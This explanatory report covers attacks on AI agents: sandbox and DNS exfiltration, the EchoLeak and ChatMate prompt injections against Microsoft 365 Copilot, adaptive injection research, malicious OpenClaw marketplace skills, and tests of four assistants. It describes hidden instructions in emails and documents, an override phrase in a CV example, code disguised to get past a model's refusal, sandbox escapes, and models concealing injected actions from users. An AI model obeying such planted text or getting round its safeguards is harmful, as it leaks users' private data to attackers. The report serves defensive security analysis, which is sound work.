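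The model's refusals gave little protection. It refused the researcher's first direct requests and any contact with domains known for security testing, but complied when the researcher disguised the request and used an ordinary domain. Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and fixed the flaw by 6 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates it 7.1 out of 10.

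*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the Claude Code case as a failure of least privilege, because the agent didn't need every command with unrestricted arguments, and of information flow, because a secret reached an unknown domain. Claude Code's developers had a check but exempted the wrong commands from it. The ChatGPT failure was closer to a breach of Anderson's first criterion, that nothing can bypass the check. OpenAI checked the routes it had considered, which apparently didn't include name lookups until its own staff found the problem.

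In October 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a leak that DNS filtering would not have stopped. It involved Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running code in isolation, whose customers can restrict a sandbox to a list of approved servers. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that AIR's researchers sent an approved server a specially made certificate, the digital document a computer uses to prove its identity. The sandbox contacted only a permitted address, but while handling the certificate, the approved server sent a request containing the data to a machine the attacker controlled.

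Vercel told AIR that it needed time because it was unclear how to patch the flaw. It did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* does not list the flaw among the filter's limits, but the page was last updated on 16 September, before AIR's disclosure.

Vercel had paid attention to this risk. In *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, published on Vercel's site in August, Tuttle (2026) wrote that hostile code needs only one network path that the sandbox's designers failed to account for, such as a leftover DNS resolver. That month Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking its sandbox, including the network filter. AIR's finding came out six weeks after the programme closed. According to AIR, the flaw appeared to be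 longstanding, so it was probably present during the programme.

Two later flaws in Claude Code are similar. Corgea's *Claude Code* describes one in which the agent could fetch any page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without asking permission. The site counts downloads, so an attacker could publish files there and read a message from which ones the agent fetched. VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* describes the other, in which the filter and the software that made the connection read the same hostname differently, so the filter approved one destination and the connection went to another.

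### Listing the routes out

An app developer who pins its servers starts from a list of the places it needs to contact, but the list for a code sandbox has to start with every way a hostile program could affect anything outside it. Besides direct connections, that includes the package proxy, the download tool, the search tool, connected apps, the resolver, and whatever channel the platform uses to collect its own logs. Engineers tend to leave the last few off a data-flow diagram because they think of them as infrastructure. ChatGPT's users could not see the resolver, so they could not take it into account when deciding what to upload.

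Each approved destination also needs an entry for what requests from the sandbox can make it do. A server that fetches other addresses can pass data on, as AIR showed, and so can a site with a public download counter. This part of the list can never be complete, because the sandbox's operator doesn't control those servers and their behaviour changes. A few single-purpose destinations are easier to reason about than many destinations or one large site where strangers can publish.

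The model's own account of its isolation doesn't belong on the list of controls. It can repeat errors in the documentation the model was given, and the model can't refuse a transfer it doesn't recognise. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted for this reason and puts the checks at enforcement points around it, such as tool gateways and mandatory proxies for outgoing traffic. These can be separate pieces of software, as long as together they check every relevant action before it happens.

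### Closing the routes, and what it costs

Egress control limits which outside destinations a system may send data to, and by which route. The safest approach is to deny everything at first and then allow only what a task needs, but defaults are often more permissive. A new Vercel sandbox, for example, can reach the whole internet until its owner restricts it. The strictest setting, "deny-all", blocks everything, including DNS.

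Between those extremes, the operator has to control which names a sandbox may look up as well as which machines it may contact. Tuttle describes a firewall that runs on the host machine, where code in the sandbox can't alter it, and applies one list of approved domains to both connections and lookups. A lookup for an unapproved name never reaches the attacker's server. Vercel warns that a customer who approves only IP address ranges, even private ones, leaves DNS lookups open for any name.

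Controlling which DNS resolver a sandbox uses is not enough to stop data from leaking through lookups. Cloudflare's *Outbound traffic* explains that with internet access off, its sandboxes can still make lookups, but only through Cloudflare's own DNS servers. This prevents a program from querying an attacker's server directly, but by itself it would not have stopped the ChatGPT leak, which also went through a legitimate resolver. The resolver also has to block lookups for unapproved names.

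A program can also get past a domain filter. Vercel's filter normally checks only the unencrypted hostname at the start of a connection, so a program can give an approved hostname there and a different one inside the encrypted request. Some shared servers accept the mismatch. The filter has to decrypt the traffic to detect this, which gives another component access to everything the sandbox sends.

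Another defence is to keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox and have the proxy attach them to approved requests on the way out. Hostile code then has no key to steal, but the proxy becomes part of the trusted computing base, so its mistakes matter more. Docker Sandboxes, a tool for isolating coding agents, had a flaw in this defence. A developer approved an add-on kit and the destinations for a key once. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the software did not check the destinations again on later runs. A malicious update to the kit could therefore name a new server, and Docker would send the developer's key there with no sign of it in the security logs. The flaw, which Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* also describes, affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, until Docker released a fix on 30 November.

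An agent that writes software has to fetch a project's code and install the packages it depends on, and Tuttle argues that keeping the sandbox fully offline makes many such jobs impractical. He suggests changing the sandbox's network access during the job. It can reach a package registry during setup, loses that access before any generated code runs, and can briefly reach an output destination at the end. This works well when someone knows the steps in advance, but an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another library will have to stop and ask.

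OpenAI offers the trade-off as a setting called Lockdown Mode. It announced the mode in February 2026 and was making it available to personal accounts by June, as Willison noted in *OpenAI Help* (2026). Lockdown Mode disables deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and replaces live browsing with cached pages. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that this caching keeps live requests from leaving OpenAI's network. These restrictions are fixed and don't depend on the model noticing anything.

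They also remove much of what people pay for, and OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting isn't for everyone. The setting aims to stop data from getting out at the last step of an attack, but it doesn't prevent the prompt injection itself. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will stop every leak, since data may still get out through connected apps or newly discovered techniques. The setting also has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

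OpenAI has instead allowed more network access in another product, ChatGPT Work. news.baeke.info (2026), summarising tests that Willison published in August, reports that Work's sandbox can access the internet, copy projects from GitHub and install packages, while the sandbox in ordinary ChatGPT still blocks outside connections. This access is much of what makes Work useful, but it also means that a threat model for the chat product's sandbox doesn't apply to Work, because a hostile program there can upload the file directly without using DNS.

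## The model's input: documents that take over Microsoft 365 Copilot

The ChatGPT leak required hostile instructions as well as a way to send data out, and Check Point's researchers supplied the instructions through a pasted prompt or a custom GPT. Microsoft 365 Copilot reads its users' email, files, calendars and chats, so an attacker can supply instructions by writing to a user. Two attacks on Copilot, EchoLeak in 2025 and ChatMate in 2026, test the third assumption, that content is data and cannot act as instructions.

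### Why a model obeys a document

The agent runtime joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model takes this sequence as input and predicts the next token. The runtime can put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and how well the model follows them depends on its training. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system later reads.

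Prompt injection resembles the SQL injection in Lilli, but developers are wrong to expect the same kind of fix. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently, and a model has no such separation between instructions and data. Researchers have tried detecting injections, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking which text is data. David C objects that all of these try to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

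He suggests treating the model as a confused deputy, which is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Suppose an office print service can read every file on the network, and an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own permissions, the employee gets the payroll. A programmer can fix this by making the service check the employee's permissions instead.

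That fix depends on knowing who made the request. When a model processes a user's question and a stranger's email together and then requests a file, there is no reliable way for the runtime to determine whether the request came from the user or the email. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security built the EchoLeak attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct it in *EchoLeak*. The attacker has no account at the victim's company and can't query Copilot, but can send an employee an ordinary-looking email with no attachment. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, Copilot's retrieval system pulls the email into the model's input alongside internal documents. The email's instructions make Copilot put the most sensitive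 details in that input into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and that request sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft had put a defence at each boundary the attack crossed:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions. The attackers phrased theirs as a request to the email's human reader, and the classifier let it through.
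- A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link and missed another that the same markup language allows.
- A content security policy, which can limit where a page loads images from as well as scripts, blocked unapproved sites. Microsoft Teams was on the approved list, and one of its services would fetch whatever outside address a request contained.

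AIR later found the last of these failures in Vercel Sandbox, where an approved server also passed the data on. Engineers can fix the link filter and the approved list by correcting a rule, but they can't fix the classifier that way because there is no complete list of the ways to phrase a request. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gave the employee no sign of what had happened.

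Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications.

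Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system. They mean a demonstration on a real product, since nobody is known to have stolen anything with it. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The earlier attacks needed someone to click a link before the data could leave. EchoLeak needs no click, which was a real advance for attackers, but it exploits a familiar weakness.

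### ChatMate

EchoLeak sent out whatever the original email specified, while ChatMate let the attacker read an answer and then ask another question. Lahav (2026) describes in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* how he developed ChatMate at Rubrik Zero Labs, a security research group.

The victim receives a routine-looking business form in Word and asks Copilot to fill it in. A white rectangle in the document hides instructions to run a Python program. Copilot normally declined to run code that inspected its surroundings, but it ran the same code when Lahav disguised it as a performance test.

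The program starts in a code sandbox with a better network boundary than ChatGPT's had. Microsoft had deliberately disabled name lookups, and Lahav found no direct route to the internet, so he went through the host machine. Ordinary code in the sandbox could edit a startup script that ran with administrator rights, which gave him control of the sandbox. An internal Azure service outside the sandbox accepted requests from inside it without a login, and flaws in that service let him run commands as administrator on the host. The host had an internet connection because Microsoft had applied the network restrictions only to the sandbox.

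The connection could also carry instructions inwards, though Lahav at first thought it was useful only for stealing documents that passed through the sandbox. The text hidden in the Word file instructed Copilot to treat the program's output as further instructions and to send the results back to the sandbox. The attacker could then type a request, which the program would print. Copilot would carry it out with the victim's access to mail, files, calendar and chats, and return the answer by the same route.

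*Ori Lahav (Rubrik Zero Labs)*, Arent's account of Lahav's conference talk, describes the demonstration. The attacker asked what was on the victim's calendar, learned of a meeting about acquiring a company, and asked a follow-up question about that company. The attacker could keep asking questions until Copilot reached its limit on turns, while the victim saw only the result of the visible instructions.

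Three boundaries failed: between the document and the model's input, between the sandbox and its host, and between the program's output and the model's input. An engineer could easily leave the third off a diagram. A sandbox is meant to contain hostile code, so any output from it, even a printed line of text, deserves no more trust than the code.

The attack had limits. Lahav found no other customers on the host, and Arent notes that Copilot couldn't edit files, which ruled out ransomware. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws when Lahav recorded the full demonstration, so he simulated the internet connection to the attacker, though he says the rest was real. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), Rubrik's summary for a business audience, calls the attack "relatively easy to do". This is hard to reconcile with Lahav's account, in which he got stuck and abandoned the project for about a month,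 although reusing the finished attack might have been easy.

Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the flaw inside the sandbox on 19 March and the escape to the host in mid-April. It assigned the escape the identifier CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10, and paid him $48,000. Lahav lists five flaws, all in the Azure products underneath Copilot, and the prompt injection that started the chain isn't among them. The fixes block this escape from the sandbox, but they don't prevent prompt injection through a document.

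Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, which covers another Copilot vulnerability, CVE-2026-24299, explains why vendors concentrate on restricting how data leaves the system. Copilot takes in private data and untrusted content by default, and prompt injection has no deterministic fix, so the outbound channel is the only place where anyone can realistically enforce limits.

### Whether better models close the gap

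Models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that static attacks, which use a fixed set of texts, had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. An adaptive attacker sees what failed and rewrites the text.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and revised them, and they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. However, they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and some of the defences were against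 jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

One of the 12, Spotlighting, uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Reddy and Gujral argue that a hard separation between outside email and internal content could have blocked EchoLeak, and they suggest a similar method, wrapping the email in tags that tell the model not to obey it. Such tags might have stopped that particular email, but they aren't a hard separation because they work only if the model follows them.

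People can find these attacks too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer, as EchoLeak did.

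Anthropic's published success rates for prompt injection depend heavily on the number of attempts and the kind of task. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures below come from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks and were reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures, reported by VentureBeat, come from the model's February 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Because the tests differ, the figures don't show which model is more resistant.

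| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| The same, with added safeguards | not reported | 57.1% after 200 |

A single resistance score for a model would not show the gap between the coding task and the graphical interface. Newer models do better still. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite attack success rates below 1% for recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude against attacks replayed from the Gray Swan competition.

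They then tested whether this solved the problem. They built 100 scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated action for the attacker to trigger. In one, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text in the booking system's reply to make the model record a set of vital signs. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams searched for text that would trigger the action, sharing notes and a leaderboard. Each agent could test 20 texts per scenario, for a total of 320.

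When the swarm used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacking model, it broke Gemini 4 Argon itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget. The other six models, three older Gemini models and three open-weight models from Chinese developers, failed in 90% to 99% of scenarios.

Those rates probably overstate the danger to a deployed product. The target actions were harmless, so a model couldn't resist the attacks by recognising the actions as dangerous, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. A smaller test kept those defences on but used a different target model and a weaker attacker. In that test, the swarm broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Still, the strongest model in the study failed to follow its own user a third of the time, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone.

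A filter in front of the model can make the agent less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of static attacks, which was already low, to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell by more than a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than static attacks had without the filter.

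### Why a 99% filter is not a boundary

A filter that stops 99% of injections is still vulnerable to repeated attempts, like the imperfect monitor that Christodorescu and colleagues imagined. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 500. A parameterised query handles every malicious name the same way, so repeating the attack doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

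But real attempts aren't independent, and the published success rates are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the formula predicts. A 4.7% success rate per attempt would give 38% after ten independent attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates for Opus 4.5 were 33.6% and 63%. Some of the benchmark's targets were probably easy to break and others nearly impossible, so more attempts at the hard ones added little. The formula can therefore overestimate the risk to a well-defended target.

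It can also be too optimistic, because attackers learn. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A developer who had stopped testing after 200 rounds would have passed them. The DeepMind swarm also sped up. Its success rate rose from 13% after 150 attempts to 34% after 320, whereas a constant rate per attempt would have produced about 26%. Saving successful strategies made a bigger difference. When Gemini 4 Argon could carry them from one scenario to the next, its success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 attempts rose from 65% to 95%.

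A falling success rate still makes the attacker work harder. Someone emailing a company doesn't get a score after each attempt, and failed attempts can expose the attacker, which is why David C recommends watching for failed tool calls. The quality of the attacking model matters too. Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, didn't break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts. An attacker who needs a frontier model and hundreds of attempts may well choose an easier victim.

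But an attacker can work through the failures before sending the victim anything. Lahav developed ChatMate against his own Copilot and a rented copy of its sandbox, and a criminal working the same way would send out only the finished document. An attacker can also send one text to many people. If it works on 1% of 10,000 mailboxes, the attacker gets into about 100 of them. Better resistance is worthwhile because it makes attacks succeed less often, but a threat model still has to cover what happens when one succeeds.

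### Private data and a way out

A threat model for an AI platform has to drop the third assumption. Every source the model reads is an entry point, including email, uploaded files, calendar invitations, web pages, retrieved passages like Lilli's, and the output of the platform's own tools. The threat model should record who can write to each source, which for a company inbox is anyone with an email address.

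Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. EchoLeak and ChatMate both needed all three. An office assistant can hardly do without the first two, so a session should require a check before combining private data with outbound actions, at least after untrusted content has entered it.

David C describes a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. If Copilot followed this rule, a session that had read a stranger's email could no longer open the company's files, and EchoLeak could not have stolen anything. But Copilot also couldn't compare a supplier's new offer with last year's contract, which is the kind of task companies buy it for.

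A less drastic version lets the session keep reading and checks what leaves it. The runtime assembles the model's input, so it can record that outside text has entered a session without relying on the model to recognise an attack. From then on, it can block outbound actions or ask the user to approve them. Arent reports that Lahav advised extensive monitoring of any session that has touched untrusted input. Some designs go further and separate the text that controls an agent from the data it handles.

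Fixed checks on output can work well. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, output filtering let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. But Copilot's link filter, also an output filter, missed a link written in a different style. Output checks also have to cover events that don't look like outbound actions. In EchoLeak the data left when the employee's software displayed a picture, and in ChatMate it left through a sandbox that supposedly had no connection.

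Asking the user for approval works best when the user's original request was specific. On *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the choice of action open, and 13.9% of the time when the request was fully specified. If someone asks Copilot to "deal with" a form, the model and any later check have little to compare an unexpected action with.

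## Tools and third-party skills: four OpenClaw-style assistants under test

An attacker using EchoLeak had to get an email into Copilot's input and wait for a search to retrieve it. An attacker who publishes an extension for an AI assistant has an easier job, because users install the text themselves. The fourth assumption is that an underlying system isolates extensions from one another and that each extension declares its permissions. OpenClaw, an assistant that users extend with third-party packages called skills, does little by default to isolate skills or make them declare their permissions.

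### OpenClaw and its marketplace

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer. The owner sends requests through a messaging app such as Signal or Telegram, and OpenClaw carries them out with shell commands, file operations and network requests, using a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and the project became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026 after several name changes. It had 247,000 stars on GitHub by 2 March 2026 and 366,000 by May. In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use on office computers in government agencies and state-run enterprises.

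Users and developers have reported many security problems. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, examined 358 GitHub issues with a security label and kept 180 that described a concrete concern, 43 of them still open. They added 162 Reddit posts. Together the reports described 59 types of weakness, most often access control failures, exposure of sensitive data, injection, and unsafe execution. They did not check whether anyone could exploit these weaknesses.

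The security firm Trail of Bits audited the code and produced a stricter count. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of them high-severity and none critical. OpenClaw has fixed all that required action. One recurring fault was that permissions got lost when an agent passed a request through several steps.

Most users get their skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) collected 85,130 skills there for *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. SkillsMP, a catalogue that also serves other agents, indexes more than four million skill files.

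### How a skill differs from a program

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to perform a new task. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a description and directions in ordinary language. When the agent uses the skill, the runtime loads the directions into the model's input, and the model selects which tools to call. Those tools run with whatever access the agent already has.

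A conventional program for summarising a spreadsheet specifies its operations in advance, so a reviewer can see that it opens one file and contacts no servers. A skill for the same job describes the goal and perhaps some steps, and the model chooses at run time between a Python script, a shell command and an outside service. The choice may change with a different file or model, so a reviewer who reads the skill can predict only roughly what the agent will do.

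Yang and colleagues illustrate the risk with a skill that summarises CSV spreadsheets. Its last step instructs the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". An agent that follows this instruction sends the data to the attacker, so the package needs no malicious code.

Such a step can also look normal while it runs. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, points out that a skill acts while the agent is working on a task the user requested. Reading credentials can look like setting up a login, and collecting files can look like gathering context. One skill in the collection, project-init, hooks into the agent's routine so that after a single use, every later session fetches and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never invokes the skill again.

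### The malicious skills of February 2026

Koi Security, a firm that protects software supply chains, audited all 2,857 skills it found on ClawHub and reported 341 malicious ones at the start of February 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, 335 belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. These skills listed a fake software prerequisite that installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs.

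VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, describes one example in *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a skill called "Yahoo Finance". The package held almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. Its instructions told Windows users to download a password-protected archive and run the program inside, and sent Mac users to a script that fetched the stealer. The report concluded that "the malware is the workflow". VirusTotal had traced 314 malicious skills to the same publisher.

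*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. No marketplace tied publications to a verified identity, whereas Apple does. By 5 February, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The attackers had also inflated the download counts and ratings of these skills so that they appeared above the genuine ones they imitated.

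Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary widely. Koi's audit found 12%. A larger scan by the security company Bitdefender, cited in *ASTELD* (2026), found more than 824 malicious skills among over 10,700, or about 8%. Another study collected 98,380 skills from public sources, ran the 4,287 that looked suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection. When Yang and colleagues reread those 157, they agreed that 95 were malicious and reclassified the rest as risky, suspicious or harmless.

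In the newest of these measurements, *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 listings from ClawHub and SkillsMP in July and August. A model classified 206 as malicious and another 132 as suspicious, 5.4% in all, and a repeat scan agreed with the first 84% of the time. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were hacking tools openly published as skills, and whether those count is a matter of policy.

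Duplicates also distort the totals. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, but only 193 remained after Yang and colleagues removed duplicates. A marketplace can therefore hold hundreds of malicious skills from a handful of attackers, and removing one campaign can change the malicious percentage a lot.

### What scanning catches

After February, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills there between February and May that nothing had blocked. One hid its payload in a file with 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another passed ClawHub's automated audit despite using much the same fake prerequisite as the February campaign. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

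Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. ClawHub's own rule-based engine never flagged a harmless skill, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. Skill-vetter, which no marketplace in the study used, gave the best overall result. It is a set of instructions that makes a coding agent inspect the package. With the open-weight model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones.

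Even that would produce many false alarms at ClawHub's size. If 5% of the 85,130 skills were malicious, the scanner would catch about 3,960 and miss about 300. It would also block about 5,100 harmless skills, more than half of everything it blocked. The 5% is an assumption, but if the true share were lower, false alarms would make up an even larger proportion of the blocked skills.

Many of these errors occur because useful skills, like malicious ones, read credentials, run commands and contact servers. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the service that had issued the key. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard made the opposite mistake in 324 of the 412 cases it missed, detecting the malicious behaviour and then dismissing it.

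A skill's behaviour can also change after it passes. Unit 42 describes money-radar, a skill that gave advice on financial products and fetched a list from its publisher's server before answering any question about money. The list contained links that earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers published copies of existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family had 1.7 million downloads, but the number of victims may be lower, since the February attackers inflated their download counts.

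MCP servers create a similar supply chain. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The agent's runtime puts the server's descriptions of its tools into the model's input, so a description can carry hidden instructions even if the tool works properly. A server can also be harmless at first and become harmful after people trust it.

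*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites two surveys. The first found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 open-source servers, and the second identified 833 vulnerable servers while examining 67,057 entries in six registries. *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked at servers that were live on the internet in July and fully audited 414 of the roughly 640 it confirmed. The number of confirmed servers fell by 41.6% between two measurements 72 hours apart. Operators seem to treat the servers as temporary, and the study found no security check that servers consistently had to pass before going live. A server approved after an inspection last week may therefore no longer be online.

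### The assistant as an operating system

Better scanning would reduce the number of malicious skills that reach users, but what those skills can do depends on the assistant. In May 2026, a research team funded by the German government and the European Research Council tested OpenClaw and three similar assistants.

The team treated an assistant as an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, the agent runtime as the kernel, and skills as programs. Tools are the system calls, which programs use to ask the kernel for files or a network connection. Just as an operating system should protect itself even if a user falls for a phishing email and runs malware, an assistant should enforce its security rules even if an attacker controls all of the model's output.

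The analogy also shows that many of these assistants lack privilege separation. A real kernel runs with privileges that ordinary programs lack, and the processor helps enforce the difference. In those assistants, the model's output, runtime, tools, saved memory and file access all sit inside one application with the same rights. Some of the security rules are written as instructions in the prompt.

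The team assumed that an attacker could write to the assistant over a messaging channel or plant something for it to consume, such as a skill, a file or a web page. The attacker knew the source code and default settings, which is realistic for open-source software, but had no direct access to the computer. The team also assumed that the process for pairing a new contact with the assistant was secure, and it left out the web management page because web security research already covers it.

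### Four assistants and 16 attacks

The three alternatives each address OpenClaw's security in a different way:

- **IronClaw** reimplements the idea with security as the priority. It is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and runs directly called tools in small sandboxes.
- **Nanobot** keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code, so that people can review it more easily.
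- **NemoClaw**, from the chip maker NVIDIA, puts OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network traffic from outside.

Each assistant ran in its own virtual machine, and the team restored a clean snapshot before every test so that one attack couldn't affect the next. To judge whether an attack had worked, the team used small monitoring programs in the Linux kernel to record events such as file writes and network packets, including those from any further processes the assistant started. ChatGPT's false denial in the "personal doctor" demonstration is a good argument for this approach. The kernel record also includes actions that the assistant later undoes.

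The 16 attacks fell into five groups. The team tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. Some attacks didn't apply to assistants that lacked the relevant feature.

| Attacks that succeeded, by group | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | Nanobot | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the tool interface | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
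| Escape from the sandbox or access to protected files | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unwanted outside contact | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **11 of 16** | **7 of 15** | **7 of 12** |

OpenClaw failed every test, even though its developers had written a formal threat model and built some policy checks. The team blames the large number of features and an immature codebase, in which much of the documented security plan had not yet been implemented.

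Sandboxing made the clearest difference. The three alternatives stopped 13 of the 15 attacks in that group, and OpenClaw, which doesn't sandbox by default, stopped none. The two attacks that got past the alternatives exploited small mistakes. One let the attacker change IronClaw's configuration, and the other exposed NemoClaw's system prompt.

Isolation between users was much worse. Two attacks that required no technical skill worked on all four assistants. In the first, one user told the assistant a secret, and it revealed the secret to a second user who asked for it. In the second, an attacker asked the assistant to send a message to an outside account, and it did, although its designers had built it to reply to people who wrote first.

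Skills were no better protected from one another. In one attack, a skill read a secret that another skill had written to a file. In the other, a script inside a skill overwrote the assistant's saved memory. Both attacks worked on the three assistants where they applied. On Android, the kernel would block one app from reading another's private files.

Tools also share the model's input, because the assistants put their results into the same running text. A harmful result from one tool can therefore influence how the model uses the next. The team found no deliberate attempt to separate the results in any of the four assistants.

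### How far the results go

The team mostly used recommended default settings, as a typical owner would. A careful owner could do better, but would need to know which settings matter. The exception was Nanobot, whose sandbox is off by default. The team turned it on because the documentation recommends it, so Nanobot's clean result in that group overstates how safe an untouched installation is.

An attack counts as a success if any of three attempts works, so the totals overstate how often unreliable attacks work. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 30% of the time has a 66% chance of counting as a success.

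Most results also depend on one open-weight model, Qwen3.5. The team repeated the OpenClaw and IronClaw tests with three other models and concluded that the choice of model made little difference to a substantial part of the attacks. This holds for IronClaw, where six of the 12 applicable attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.5, the most capable of the three. The conclusion is less convincing for OpenClaw, where the number of successes fell from 16 to five. Five is probably too low, because the team saved money by not rewriting those attacks for the new models. Still, the more capable model evidently refused many attacks that OpenClaw's runtime would have allowed.

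GPT-5.5's refusals were sometimes partial. In the cross-user test on IronClaw, it read the other user's secret and then returned a redacted version. Because the runtime had already given it access, a different prompt might have extracted the full text.

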